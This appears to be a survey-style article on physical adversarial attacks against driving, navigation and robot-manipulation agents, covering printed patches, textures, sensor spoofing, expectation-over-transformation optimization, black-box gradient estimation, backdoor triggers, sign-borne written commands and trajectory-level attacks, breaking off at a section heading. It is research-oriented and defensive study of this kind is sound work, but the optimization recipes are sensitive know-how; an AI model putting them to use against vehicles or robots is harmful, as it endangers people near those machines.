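# Physical attacks on what driving, navigating and manipulating agents observe

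## What a physical attack on an agent's observations is

A physical attack on an agent's observations is a deliberate change to a machine's surroundings, or to the signals that reach its sensors, that leads the software controlling the machine to choose a wrong action. The machine can be a car, a drone, a wheeled robot or a robot arm. The attacker uses things such as stickers on a road sign, a patterned poster on a wall or a laser aimed at a distance sensor, and never touches the machine's computer.

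Physical attacks on agents' observations grew out of research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a neural network misread them. Most of that research involves editing image files. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) uses the term "physically realizable" only for examples that still work on a model when it views them in the three-dimensional world from various positions. Attacking an agent is harder still, because the agent keeps moving while the attack is in view, and each action changes what it sees next.

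### State, observation and action

An agent senses, decides and acts, over and over. Let *s* stand for the true state of the world at one moment: where the robot is, where the obstacles are, how the light falls. The sensors turn the state into an observation *o*, which is all the agent receives. It may hold camera images, distances from a lidar (a sensor that measures range with laser pulses), joint angles or a satellite position. The policy, written π, is the learned function that turns the observation into an action *a*, such as a steering angle or a movement of the gripper. The action and the physics of the world then produce the next state *s′*. In symbols, with *g* for sensing and *f* for physics:

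*o* = *g*(*s*),  *a* = π(*o*),  *s′* = *f*(*s*, *a*)

A physical attacker can interfere with this loop in two ways. The attacker can add an object *d* to the scene. The sensors still work correctly, but they now record a scene that contains *d*, so the observation becomes *g*(*s* with *d*). The attacker can also change *g* itself with a false signal or an obstruction, so that the same true state yields a different observation. An attacker who has broken into the software instead changes the stored numbers after the observation is made, so the policy receives *o* + η, where η is the change.

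A physical attacker can often change only part of *o*. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studies a small robot whose policy takes a camera image and a lidar scan as input. A printed patch changes the image but not the scan. Because the scan differs on every run, a fixed patch works less reliably than it appears to when the attacker controls the whole input.

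A test runs in closed loop when the agent's actions change what it sees next. Scoring a policy on recorded frames leaves out that feedback, which can help or hurt the attacker. A disturbed image can alter the start of a movement, which shifts the camera so that the next image comes from a worse position. But the rest of the system can also compensate for an error. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, a systematization of 53 papers on the security of AI in autonomous driving, point out that missing a distant object may not matter for emergency braking, and that the tracking software behind a detector may tolerate a miss. Fooling one model is therefore called component-level success, to distinguish it from system-level success, which means making the whole vehicle or robot misbehave. The best-known road-sign result is a component-level success. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017),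 in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. Their classifier, which did not control the car, gave the wrong answer they had chosen in 84.8% of the video frames.

### Policies learned from reward and from demonstration

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its policy to increase the total reward over an episode, known as the return. Some algorithms, such as deep Q-networks (DQN), learn a value for every available action and pick the action with the highest value. Others, such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjust the policy directly and train a second network, the critic, to estimate the return the agent can expect. An attacker with access to these values can use them to find the moments when a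 wrong action would reduce the return most.

Imitation learning trains a network on human demonstrations instead of a reward. People drive the car or steer the robot arm by remote control while a recorder stores the sensor data and the person's actions, and the network is trained to produce the same action for the same observation. Most end-to-end driving policies (networks that map camera images directly to steering and speed, or to a planned path) learn this way, and so do most vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take images and a written instruction and output robot actions. Demonstrations include few examples of recovering from a mistake, so an agent that an attack has pushed off the path the demonstrators took can soon encounter observations unlike anything in its training data.

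Both kinds of policy appear in this literature because an attack on a trained agent needs only the function π, regardless of how it was trained. *Improving Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) makes the strong claim that any method for fooling an image classifier also works on a reinforcement-learned policy that chooses from a fixed list of actions. The early experiments used reinforcement learning and video games. Attention has since moved to VLAs, which account for 25 of the 58 attack records collected up to 15 August 2026 in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

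Two simulated test beds come up repeatedly. CARLA is an open-source driving simulator with towns, traffic and weather, in which a policy can drive a car in closed loop. LIBERO is a set of task suites for a simulated robot arm. Each task comes with a written instruction and human demonstrations.

### Why a new perturbation for every frame does not count

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, gave the first demonstration that adversarial inputs disrupt a trained reinforcement-learning agent. They took policies that play four Atari games and altered each input image with the fast gradient sign method:

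η = ε · sign(∇ₒ *J*)

*J* is a loss that rises as the policy moves away from the action it currently prefers. The gradient ∇ₒ *J* gives the direction to change each pixel to raise the loss, and the attacker moves every pixel by the same amount ε in that direction. With ε at 0.001 and pixel values from 0 to 1, the agents in many cases lost half their score or more. Changes that small vanish when a computer stores the image in the usual 8 bits, so no printer or camera could reproduce them.

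Size is not the only problem with such experiments, because the attacker also reads each image, computes a new η for it and adds η before the policy sees the image. Tekgul and Marchal (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, object that some of these methods are too slow for an agent that must respond at once, and that an agent may already hold clean earlier frames in memory. They computed a single universal perturbation in advance and added it to everything the agent saw. This took about 0.027 milliseconds per step, against roughly 1.8 for earlier attacks, and reduced the return in Atari games by up to 100%. Their method removes the speed problem, but the pattern still lands on the same pixels wherever the camera points, whereas an object in the world grows in the image as the agent approaches, moves across it as the agent turns, and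 drops out of view.

Xiao, Peng and colleagues (2019) compared twelve attacks in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* and marked all ten on observations as not physically applicable. They suggested that a real attacker would need a virus in the image-processing software or control of the wireless link. The one attack they marked as physical changes the dynamics of the environment. Huang, Papernot and colleagues had earlier ended their own paper by suggesting a physical attack on observations, in which paint strategically placed on a road surface could confuse a car's lane-following policy.

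### Conditions for physical realizability

Four conditions separate a physical attack from a simulated edit of the input.

1. The change happens outside the software, in the world or at the sensor.
2. It stays fixed while the agent moves, or moves as a physical thing can.
3. Someone can make it with real materials or equipment.
4. It works from views that the attacker does not choose.

Shen and colleagues use the first condition to decide which papers to include, and they leave out those that assume pixel-level changes without arguing that anyone could produce them on a road.

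The second condition restricts the attacker most. A digital attacker can use a new pattern in every frame, whereas a physical attacker must choose an object before the run and cannot replace it. The advantage is that the object appears in every frame while it is in view, including the frames that the agent keeps in memory. The object can still move or change shape as physics allows. Patterned clothing folds as its wearer walks, and another vehicle can carry a poster. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) is an extreme case, in which the movement itself is the attack. In simulated two-player robotics games, an opponent trained for less than 3% of the victim's training time reliably won by moving its body in ways that produced natural but disruptive observations, without becoming a strong player.

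Many patterns that work digitally fail when they are physically made. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) explains that printers and displays reproduce only part of the color range that an image file can hold. Changes too faint for the camera to register also have no effect. A common way to handle the color limit is to penalize each color in the pattern by its distance from a set of printable colors. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) argues that this set is usually a fixed reference palette rather than a measurement of the printer in use, so a pattern can satisfy the penalty and still print in the wrong colors.

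Changing views cause the most trouble for someone attacking a moving agent. Eykholt and colleagues note that the camera's distance and angle vary continuously, and that lighting, weather and dirt on the sign or lens also affect the image. They add that the attacker controls the sign but not its background. The evidence that attacks work across views is often weaker than their success rates suggest. According to *AdvScene* (2026), most studies report results at a few sampled distances or viewpoints and do not chart how the effect varies over the continuous range in a real scene. Unlike the first condition, this one can be met to varying degrees, so a claim that an attack is "physical" is only as strong as the range of views tested.

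### Delivery channels

| Channel | What the attacker supplies | Where it enters | Main constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat patch | A confined, visible printed pattern on a wall, floor, road or object | World | Shrinks with distance and flattens at steep angles |
| Texture | An optimized coloring wrapped around a three-dimensional object | World | Different parts show from different sides |
| Object | A thing with a chosen shape or position | World | May alter the physics of the task as well as its appearance |
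| Projected light | A pattern from a projector or laser | World if it falls on a surface, sensor if it shines into the camera | Competes with ambient light |
| False sensor signal | Fake lidar returns, satellite signals or sound | Sensor | Needs equipment matched to the sensor |

*A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) separates attacks that modify the target object, for example by painting a pattern on a car, from attacks that leave it untouched. This distinction is less useful for agents because a policy has no single target object. A driving policy takes in the road, the roadside and the sky together, and a pattern anywhere in view may change its output.

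The last row of the table is spoofing, which means sending a sensor a false physical signal that passes for a genuine one. *Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a civilian drone hijacked with a counterfeit GPS signal. The paper classifies spoofing as a physical attack and adversarial attacks on models as digital. That division doesn't work well here because a printed patch is both. The attacker optimizes it against a model, as with an image file, and then hangs it on a wall.

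### What the attacker knows and wants

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the victim model's architecture and parameters and can compute gradients through it. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit inputs and observe outputs. Surveys place a gray-box attacker in between, with partial knowledge such as the architecture. Most patch optimization needs gradients, so an attacker who can't compute the victim's usually optimizes the patch on a substitute, called a surrogate model, and hopes for model transfer, meaning that the patch also works on the victim. Xiao and colleagues describe one way to get a surrogate, which is to query the victim, record its outputs and train a copy to imitate them.

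Huang, Papernot and colleagues tested how well attacks on Atari agents work when the attacker lacks access to the agent's policy. Perturbations computed on another policy from the same training algorithm did less damage than white-box ones, and perturbations from a different algorithm did less still, though they continued to lower the score significantly for most games. Those perturbations were digital, and a physical attack without access to the model would also lose effectiveness through printing and changes in viewpoint. Eykholt and colleagues nevertheless defend the white-box assumption for cars, because an attacker might reconstruct a close approximation of the model by reverse engineering and because defenders need to know what a powerful adversary could do.

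An attack's goal can be untargeted, where any failure is enough, or targeted, where the attacker wants one particular outcome. Shen and colleagues sort the outcomes in driving research into safety hazards such as collisions, traffic violations such as running a stop sign, and loss of mobility, where a phantom obstacle or a permanent false red light keeps the car from moving. The failure rate, the share of trials in which the agent does not complete its task, is a suitable measure for an untargeted attack. A high failure rate does not show that the attacker controls the agent, because a robot that drops everything at random also fails every time. Targeted attacks must therefore be measured by how often the agent does the specific thing the attacker chose.

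### Classifying an attack by the earliest distorted stage

A patch on a table can distort what a VLA sees, then its reasoning, then its movements, so the attack could be classified under any of the three. In their survey of robots built on large pretrained models, Liu and colleagues propose classifying an attack by the first point at which the attacker directly makes some part of the system untrustworthy, which they call the first compromised trust boundary. An attack then has four parts: the entry boundary, the mechanism, the path by which the effect spreads, and the final consequence. The consequence, such as a collision with a person, does not identify the entry boundary.

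The survey distinguishes twelve surfaces through which an attack can enter, from the model's supply chain to the motors. It classifies an attack using twelve questions in order, and the first "yes" determines the surface. The first three are whether malicious influence entered through training data or a model component, through the channel for the user's own commands, or through memory, retrieved documents or tool outputs. The next three are whether the attack is meaningful content in the scene that the sensor reads correctly, such as a sign or a label; whether it alters a raw signal, such as an image, a sound or a lidar scan; and whether it alters structured state, such as position or joint angles. The remaining questions concern internal reasoning, plans, action code, networks, other robots and actuators.

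Patches, textures and spoofed camera or lidar signals fall under the fifth question, and false position or joint readings fall mostly under the sixth. Raw perception appears in 29 of the 58 attack records, as does the interface through which a model issues actions. Structured state appears in 4. A record can have several labels. Liu and colleagues warn that the counts reflect research attention and are little guide to real-world danger.

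The rule locates an attack well, but it does not test for physical realizability. It puts pixel edits inside a computer in the same class as posters on a wall, and Liu and colleagues find real-world validation weaker than digital evaluation. The rule also treats a printed word as content that the sensor reads correctly and a printed patch as a corrupted signal, although a camera records both equally faithfully. The difference is that the network reads the word as a person would but responds to the patch in a way no person would.

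### Borderline cases

Borderline cases are easier to classify if we suppose that the policy receives, instead of its sensor data, correct information about everything its task depends on, including positions, obstacles, the road and the goal. An attack on observations would then have no effect, so any attack that still worked must act on something else. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes a similar distinction, specifying that an observation attack does not change the transition from state and action to next state.

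- A backdoor is a hidden response that an attacker plants during training, and its printed trigger, such as the floor patch that Huang, Ye and colleagues laid in front of a TurtleBot3 robot, meets all four conditions at run time. The weakness comes from poisoned training, however, so Liu and colleagues file backdoors under the supply chain, and success says little about robots that nobody tampered with.
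- A sign with a written command, as in the CHAI attack, deceives nobody's camera; the fault is that the model obeys text it should only read. It counts, since the command arrives solely through what the agent sees.
- An object whose shape makes it hard to grip, the idea behind AdvGrasp, belongs here only so far as the shape misleads the robot about where to grasp. If the gripper would slip even with exact knowledge of the shape, the attack works through mechanics.
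- Tape on a lens counts, because it alters sensing from outside the software. It is also the nearest physical relative of a universal perturbation, as it covers the same pixels in every frame.
- A mirror counts too. The sensor works as designed, but the policy receives a reflected scene as though it lay behind the glass.
- A push on the robot's body does not count, since it changes the true state and the sensors report the change correctly. The same goes for two manipulations that Xiao and colleagues list as attacks on dynamics, altering the surface of a road and shifting a robot's distribution of mass.

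## Making a printed pattern work across distances and viewing angles

### Why a pattern computed for one image fails in print

A pattern optimized against a single image can make the model err, but its effect depends on the exact pixel values of that image. Printing the pattern and viewing it through a camera changes almost all of those values. *TRAP* (2026), an attack on the reasoning of VLAs, reports that a patch optimized only on a computer generally loses its effect once printed.

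Color accounts for part of the loss. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* printed a chart of 216 colors on the printer planned for the decals, then scanned it to measure the printed colors. They were on average 46% less saturated than the requested ones, and the median color was off by 14.4 units on a scale where one or two units are barely visible. The camera then adds random noise, and its automatic exposure makes the same patch lighter or darker depending on the rest of the scene.

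A camera captures less of a pattern's detail from farther away. The same experimenters worked with a decal 2 meters wide and 256 pattern pixels across, viewed from the air at 5.6 centimeters per image pixel. The decal spans only about 36 image pixels, so each image pixel blends roughly seven pattern pixels in each direction, and any effect that relied on finer detail disappears.

A flat patch also looks narrower from the side. At 60 degrees from the front, it appears half as wide. The edge of the camera frame or an object in front may also cut off part of it.

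### Expectation over transformation

The usual remedy is to optimize the pattern for its average effect over many simulated views, lightings and print errors. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced this method and called it expectation over transformation (EOT). Applied to a policy π, it solves

*p*\* = arg minₚ { Eₜ [ *L*( π(*o* ⊕ₜ *p*), *b* ) ] + λ · *N*(*p*) },  with *t* drawn from *T*

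Here *p* is the pattern and *t* is one view of it, with a particular distance, angle, brightness and print error. *T* is the range of views the attacker expects. The expression *o* ⊕ₜ *p* is the observation *o* with the pattern pasted in as it would look in view *t*. The loss *L* is small when the policy chooses *b*, the action the attacker wants, and E takes the average over views. *N* is a penalty for colors the printer can't produce, and λ sets its weight. The attacker can't average over every possible view, so they repeat a short loop on random samples.

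Each round starts by sampling views and lighting, from ranges that differ a good deal between attacks. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), which attacks traffic signs, rotates the image by up to 15 degrees either way, scales it by 0.9 to 1.1 and varies brightness by 20%. *Vision Transformers* (2025) rotates the patch by up to 20 degrees, resizes it to between 25% and 125%, and adds shear and noise. Apparent size is inversely proportional to distance, so scaling by 0.9 to 1.1 imitates a change in distance of about a fifth, while 25% to 125% imitates a fivefold change. By comparison, a sign appears to grow eightfold as a car approaches it from 40 feet to 5 feet.

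The attacker then pastes the pattern into each image by a perspective transformation, or homography. As written out in *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026), it sends a point (*u*, *v*) on the flat pattern to the image point (*x*, *y*) through a 3 × 3 matrix of numbers *h*:

*x* = (*h*₁₁*u* + *h*₁₂*v* + *h*₁₃) / (*h*₃₁*u* + *h*₃₂*v* + *h*₃₃)

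*y* = (*h*₂₁*u* + *h*₂₂*v* + *h*₂₃) / (*h*₃₁*u* + *h*₃₂*v* + *h*₃₃)

The shared denominator grows with distance from the camera, so the far edge of the patch appears shorter than the near edge. The image positions of the patch's four corners determine the whole matrix.

Before pasting the pattern, the attacker can change its colors to those the camera is likely to record. *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks* fits a cubic polynomial to a printed color chart photographed by the robot's camera and keeps the polynomial fixed during optimization. *TRAP* instead trains a small network on a color board and a photograph of its printout.

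The policy processes each pasted image, and the attacker averages the losses and their gradients over the samples. A small step along the averaged gradient changes the pattern to strengthen the attack on average across the sampled views, even if it weakens the attack in some of them. The attacker then repeats the process with new samples. For three-dimensional objects, Athalye and colleagues used 40 views per round and reused up to 80% of them in the next round, because new poses took a lot of computation.

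Simulated views need to match real ones well. *AdvScene* points out that simple pasting can keep a patch facing the camera in views where the real patch would be slanted or partly hidden. It compared predictions with photographs from seven real scenes. Overall success rates agreed to 93.54% for pasting and to 99.30% for a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene. The errors from pasting were concentrated in close, slanted views, where it predicted high success but the physical patch almost never worked.

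### Keeping the pattern printable

The most common form of the penalty *N* is the non-printability score, which Eykholt and colleagues took over from earlier work on printed eyeglass frames that fooled face recognition:

*N*(*p*) = Σ*c* Π*q* |*c* − *q*|

The sum runs over the colors *c* in the pattern and the product over the printable colors *q*. The product is zero when *c* matches any printable color, so only unprintable colors add to the score.

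A smaller palette does not always weaken the attack, even though it leaves the attacker fewer options. The aerial decal experiments optimized two patches with identical settings, one restricted to an evenly spaced set of colors and the other to colors measured from the printer. They counted only success beyond that of an unoptimized decal of the same size. Over three repeated runs, the measured colors strengthened the attack on three of six models that label every pixel of an image, but weakened it on two of four object detectors and on a model that takes its categories from a text prompt. Success rates ranged from 3.5% to 13.6% across palettes that differed in hue but had the same number of colors, lightness and saturation, so which colors a printer offers evidently matters more than how many there are or how vivid they are.

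The experimenters then stuck printed decals on die-cast model vehicles and recorded no successes. The test was too small to show that the physical success rate is lower than the simulated rate of 12.1%, because it only puts an upper limit of 13.3% on the physical rate.

Accounting for viewpoint changes seems to matter more than printability. *AdvScene* found that adding realistic viewpoint changes to the optimization widened the range of positions from which a patch worked, while penalties for unprintable colors and rough texture mainly affected how printable and smooth the patch was.

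### A worked example with five angles

Suppose a policy tends to choose the wrong action when it sees vertical stripes about 4 pixels wide. The numbers here are invented, but the geometry is real. A stripe that looks *w* pixels wide from the front looks *w* cos θ pixels wide from an angle θ. Let the wrong action's lead over the right one be

lead = 2.5 − (*w* cos θ − 4)²

so that the attack works whenever the lead is positive. An attacker who considers only the frontal view picks *w* = 4. One who maximizes the average lead over −60, −30, 0, 30 and 60 degrees gets *w* = 4 · Σcos θ / Σcos² θ = 4 · 3.732 / 3, or almost exactly 5.

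| Viewing angle | Lead with 4-pixel stripes | Lead with 5-pixel stripes |
|---|---|---|
| −60° | −1.50 | 0.25 |
| −30° | 2.21 | 2.39 |
| 0° | 2.50 | 1.50 |
| 30° | 2.21 | 2.39 |
| 60° | −1.50 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.79 | 1.36 |

The averaged pattern works at all five angles, though less well head-on than the frontal pattern, which fails at both steep angles.

Averaging cannot make one stripe work at every angle. The stripe must be more than 9.3 pixels wide to work at 75 degrees but no more than 5.6 pixels wide to work from the front, so no single width works for both. Athalye and colleagues say their method can fail in two ways: the attacker may ask for too wide a range of transformations, as here, or set too tight a limit on visible change. Real patterns give the optimizer more options than this example because they have thousands of adjustable pixels and can mix stripes of several widths.

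### Origin of the method, 2017

Two groups worked on the problem at about the same time, and both attacked image classifiers that did not control an agent. Athalye and colleagues first altered 1,000 flat images so that a standard classifier would give each one a randomly chosen wrong label. They tested each image under 1,000 random changes of scale, rotation, brightness, noise and position, and the classifier gave the chosen label in 96.4% of the tests on average. For 200 textures on simulated three-dimensional objects, the average was 83.4%.

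They then 3D-printed two objects in color. The classifier labeled a turtle a rifle, as intended, in 82 of 100 photographs taken from many sides. It gave another wrong answer in 16 and the right one in 2. It labeled a baseball an espresso, also as intended, in 59 of 100. Because colors varied from one print to the next, the group multiplied each color channel by a random factor between 0.7 and 1.3 and shifted it by a random amount during optimization, instead of trying to predict the printed colors. The resulting texture tolerated color errors.

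Eykholt and colleagues optimized their stop-sign stickers over synthetic transformations and real photographs of signs at various distances and angles, because they thought synthetic transformations alone would miss subtle physical effects. Athalye and colleagues objected that taking and preparing many photographs for each pattern may be laborious or infeasible, and that the approach doesn't extend to three-dimensional objects. The recent robot attacks described above fall between these positions, simulating the geometry but measuring the colors from a photograph.

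Eykholt and colleagues chose where to put the stickers by first optimizing a pattern over the whole sign, with a penalty that favored changing few pixels. The changes concentrated in the regions to which the classifier was most sensitive. A second optimization used a mask that confined the pattern to those regions and made it look like graffiti.

One experiment tested an abstract sticker design from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet and up to 60 degrees. The design produced the intended wrong label in all 15 on one classifier and in 12 on another. The three misses came at 5 feet and 45 degrees, 10 feet and 15 degrees, and 15 feet and 15 degrees. Failures don't simply increase with angle, since the attack succeeded at 5 feet and 60 degrees. The experimenters had cropped each image by hand to match the images used in the optimization. With partly random crops, the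 average success rates fell to 70% and 60%.

### Three ways to get a gradient

The loop above needs to know how a change to each pattern pixel changes the loss. For a flat patch, pasting supplies this directly. With a mask *M* that is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, the pasted image is

*o* ⊕ₜ *p* = (1 − *M*) ⊙ *o* + *M* ⊙ *t*(*p*)

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Every image pixel inside the patch is a weighted mix of a few pattern pixels, so the gradient at the image pixel flows back to them with the same weights. The attacker has to be able to compute gradients through the victim or a surrogate. In *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026), the surrogate is the public vision-language model from which the victim's developers fine-tuned their VLA, and the attacker never touches the VLA itself.

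Making a texture for a three-dimensional object requires a renderer, a program that draws the object as the camera would see it. Athalye and colleagues noticed that for a fixed pose and lighting, a simple renderer is linear in the texture. The image equals *Mx* + *b*, where *x* is the texture, *b* is the background and the matrix *M* (unrelated to the mask) records which texture pixels contribute to which image pixels. They modified an existing renderer to output *M* and *b* for each pose, then differentiated the formula. Tex3D, which textures the objects that robot arms grasp, also differentiates through rendering. However, each texture fits only one object. For this reason, *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) argues for flat patches, which an attacker can reuse without tailoring a texture to the target's shape.

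A black-box attacker without a surrogate has to estimate the gradient from queries. The simplest estimate changes one pixel slightly up and then slightly down and compares the losses:

∂*L*/∂*oᵢ* ≈ [ *L*(*o* + *h* *eᵢ*) − *L*(*o* − *h* *eᵢ*) ] / 2*h*

Here *eᵢ* picks out pixel *i* and *h* is a small number. An image of 84 × 84 pixels needs 14,112 queries. Xiao and colleagues use fewer by testing a random set of pixels and then only the neighbors of those with large effects, since strong gradients tend to cluster.

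They measured the trade-off on a simulated racing game, using digital perturbations against a policy that scored 571.4 without an attack. Full estimation reduced the score to 11.9. The sampling method reduced it to 220.6 after 10 rounds, at about 1,230 queries per image, and to 43.2 after 40 rounds, at about 3,500. To avoid making this many queries for every frame, they also averaged the estimated gradients over a few early frames and reused one perturbation afterwards. Query-based attacks are still used against newer models. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) includes a version that uses only the sequence of actions a vision-language-action (VLA) model predicts and optimizes one patch over many observations.

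### A printed patch against a reinforcement-learned robot

The first version of the paper by Xiao and colleagues, from 2019, has no test on real hardware. The 2022 conference version, with Xinlei Pan as first author, adds an experiment on an Anki Vector, a small toy robot with a camera. Xiao and colleagues believe this is the first adversarial attack on a physical robot's reinforcement-learned policy.

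The robot could go forward, turn left or turn right in a closed playground. It received a reward of 3 for each move forward and −10 for hitting anything. An episode ended when the robot hit the wall or after 200 steps. The experimenters trained a DQN policy on the camera images until its performance stopped improving.

For the attack they took a camera image *I* and looked up the action with the lowest value, which is the one the policy considered worst. This became the target *b*. They then searched for an altered image *I′* that would make the policy choose *b* even when only a piece of *I′* was visible:

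*I′* = arg min Σᵢ Σⱼ CE( π( *Tⱼ*( *I* ⊙ (1 − *Kᵢ*) + *I′* ⊙ *Kᵢ* ) ), *b* )

Each mask *Kᵢ* shows the altered image inside a randomly chosen rectangle and the original image everywhere else, so that any part of the pattern can mislead the policy. Each *Tⱼ* is a random change of contrast, brightness or rotation. CE is the cross-entropy, a loss that falls as the policy gives more probability to *b*. A DQN outputs values instead of probabilities, so the experimenters converted them by exponentiating each value and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

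The researchers made one patch with exact gradients (white-box) and another with gradients estimated from queries (black-box). They printed *I′*, cut out a random piece and mounted it in front of the robot or to the left, right, above or below. For each position, they placed the robot at 50 viewing angles between −60 and 60 degrees.

| Position of the patch | White-box success | Black-box success |
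|---|---|---|
| Front | 55% | 50% |
| Below | 48% | 38% |
| Above | 42% | 33% |
| Right | 37% | 31% |
| Left | 33% | 29% |

The black-box patch was nearly as effective as the white-box one at the front, which suggests that an attacker who can query a policy doesn't need its parameters. Both patches lost effectiveness away from the front, despite the random masks. The experimenters' list of transformations doesn't include perspective, so the optimization never covered a patch seen at a slant. Each rate pools all 50 angles, so it's unclear whether the failures cluster at the steep ones.

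The rates are hard to interpret because the results include no control, such as the same views without a patch or with an ordinary picture of the same size. A policy that chose among its three actions at random would pick the target action a third of the time, about as often as the policy did with patches on the left and right, though a trained policy doesn't choose at random. The target action may also have been correct in some views, since going forward is the worst choice when the robot faces a wall but the best one after it has turned away.

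The number of trials is also uncertain. If each angle had contributed one view, every rate would be a multiple of 2%, but 55% and 33% are not. The experimenters must have scored several images per angle or averaged in some other way. With 50 independent views, the margin of error on a rate of 55% would be about 14 percentage points, far more than the 5-point difference between the white-box and black-box patches at the front.

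The experiment's main limitation is that it scores single views rather than closed-loop runs, so the table doesn't report how often the robot hit a wall or how much reward it lost over an episode. A wrong turn in the open loses the robot a few points and may take the patch out of view, whereas one wrong step forward beside a wall ends the episode. With a success rate of 55% per view, the robot could therefore collide often or hardly ever.

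## Steering an agent over time with one fixed object

### From one frame to a trajectory

An attack on a frame succeeds when the policy chooses a wrong action for one image, while an attack on a trajectory must cause a long series of actions that takes the agent somewhere it should not be or makes it fail its task. The attacker must choose one pattern before the run, and the agent's misled actions then determine the views from which it sees that pattern. Expectation over transformation does not model this dependence, because it samples each view independently of the policy's earlier actions.

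With the symbols from the first section, and *k* counting time steps, the attacker solves

*p*\* = arg minₚ Σₖ ℓ(*s*ₖ),  for *k* = 1 to *T*

where *o*ₖ = *g*(*s*ₖ with *p*),  *a*ₖ = π(*o*ₖ),  *s*ₖ₊₁ = *f*(*s*ₖ, *a*ₖ)

The loss ℓ is small when the agent is where the attacker wants it, and *T* is the number of steps the attacker plans for. The pattern *p* has no time index, because the same object has to serve at every step. If we treat the policy's action as depending on the state and the pattern, the effect of a small change in *p* develops as

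d*s*ₖ₊₁/d*p* = (∂*f*/∂*s* + ∂*f*/∂*a* · ∂π/∂*s*) · d*s*ₖ/d*p* + ∂*f*/∂*a* · ∂π/∂*p*

The last term is the pattern's immediate effect on the current action. The term before it is the error the pattern has already caused, multiplied by the factor in brackets, which combines the physics with the policy's reaction to the agent's new position. Past errors shrink when this factor's magnitude is below 1 and grow when it is above 1.

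Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, measured how much less effective an attack is when it ignores this dependence. They attacked the lane-centering function of OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system in which a network finds the lane lines and a conventional controller steers. The steering can turn only slightly between two images, so completely fooling the network on one image moves a car at 45 mph sideways by at most 0.3 millimeters. Sato and colleagues therefore simulated the car's motion and shifted and rotated recorded images to match its changing position. A 12-meter patch optimized this way drove the car out of its lane in 66% of scenarios, while one optimized by expectation over transformation on a single frame never did. With 36-meter patches, the rates were 100% and 50%. The comparison somewhat favors the trajectory method, since the same motion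 model also generated the test runs.

Even a well-optimized fixed pattern is weaker than one that changes with every frame. In attacks on end-to-end driving planners using recorded drives, *Off the Rails* (2026) reports collision rates of 13.6% for a single unchanging patch and 38.4% for digital perturbations.

### How errors compound and how feedback corrects them

Suppose a lane-keeping policy sees a misleading patch for the first ten steps of a run. Let *x* be the car's distance in meters from the lane center. At each step the policy removes a fifth of that distance, while the patch pushes the car 0.05 meters to the side:

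*x*ₖ₊₁ = *x*ₖ − 0.2 *x*ₖ + 0.05

The numbers are invented, except for the distance needed to leave the lane, which Sato and colleagues put at 0.285 meters on a local road and 0.735 meters on a highway. The patch fools the policy at all ten steps, but the car cannot move more than 0.25 meters from the center, because at that distance the correction exactly cancels the push. The car returns to the center once the patch is out of view.

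Now suppose the policy corrects properly only within 0.2 meters of the center. Farther out, it misjudges its position and its offset grows by 10% at each step, as might happen with an imitation-learned policy whose demonstrations rarely strayed that far.

| After step | Policy that always corrects | Policy that corrects only within 0.2 m |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| 8 | 0.21 m | 0.21 m |
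| 10 (patch leaves view) | 0.22 m | 0.36 m |
| 14 | 0.09 m | 0.52 m |
| 18 | 0.04 m | 0.76 m |

The second car leaves its highway lane eight steps after it last saw the patch. If the patch had been in view for only five steps, the offset would have peaked at 0.17 meters and both policies would have recovered. So the outcome depends on whether the patch can push the agent into a state from which the policy can't recover. Single-frame success rates don't measure this.

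Theoretical work on imitation learning shows that a policy's ordinary mistakes can also grow over time. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) separates the error a policy makes on the expert's path from the error it accumulates when it controls the system itself. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the accumulated error can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even when the system and the expert are both stable. It also shows that sufficiently varied demonstrations avoid the problem, so an imitation-learned agent's response to an attack probably depends on how varied its demonstrations were.

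Timing also matters for policies trained by reinforcement learning. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ARB4WM*, attacked four agents of the Dreamer family, which learn an internal model of their surroundings and keep a running memory. The attacks were digital and used a new perturbation for each attacked frame rather than one fixed object. For one type of attack on four simulated control tasks, the agents' average score, as a share of the maximum, was 0.55 when the attacker altered every frame, 0.73 when the attacker altered only the first half of the run, and 0.80 for only the second half. Altering every second frame gave 0.78, and every fourth frame 0.94, so frequent clean images let the agents recover.

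Zhang and colleagues attribute the damage from early attacks to errors stored in the agents' memory. The agents' physical situation could explain it equally well, because a simulated walker that has fallen must get up whatever is in its memory.

Runs also drift without an attack, which makes attacks harder to score. *ReasonBreak* (2026), which attacks driving models that reason in words, subtracts the drift of clean runs and counts an attack as successful if the remaining deviation, averaged over some stretch of consecutive steps, exceeds a threshold. This can catch a late failure that an average over the whole run would hide, and it is less sensitive to noise than scoring a single step.

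### A targeted attack on a racing policy

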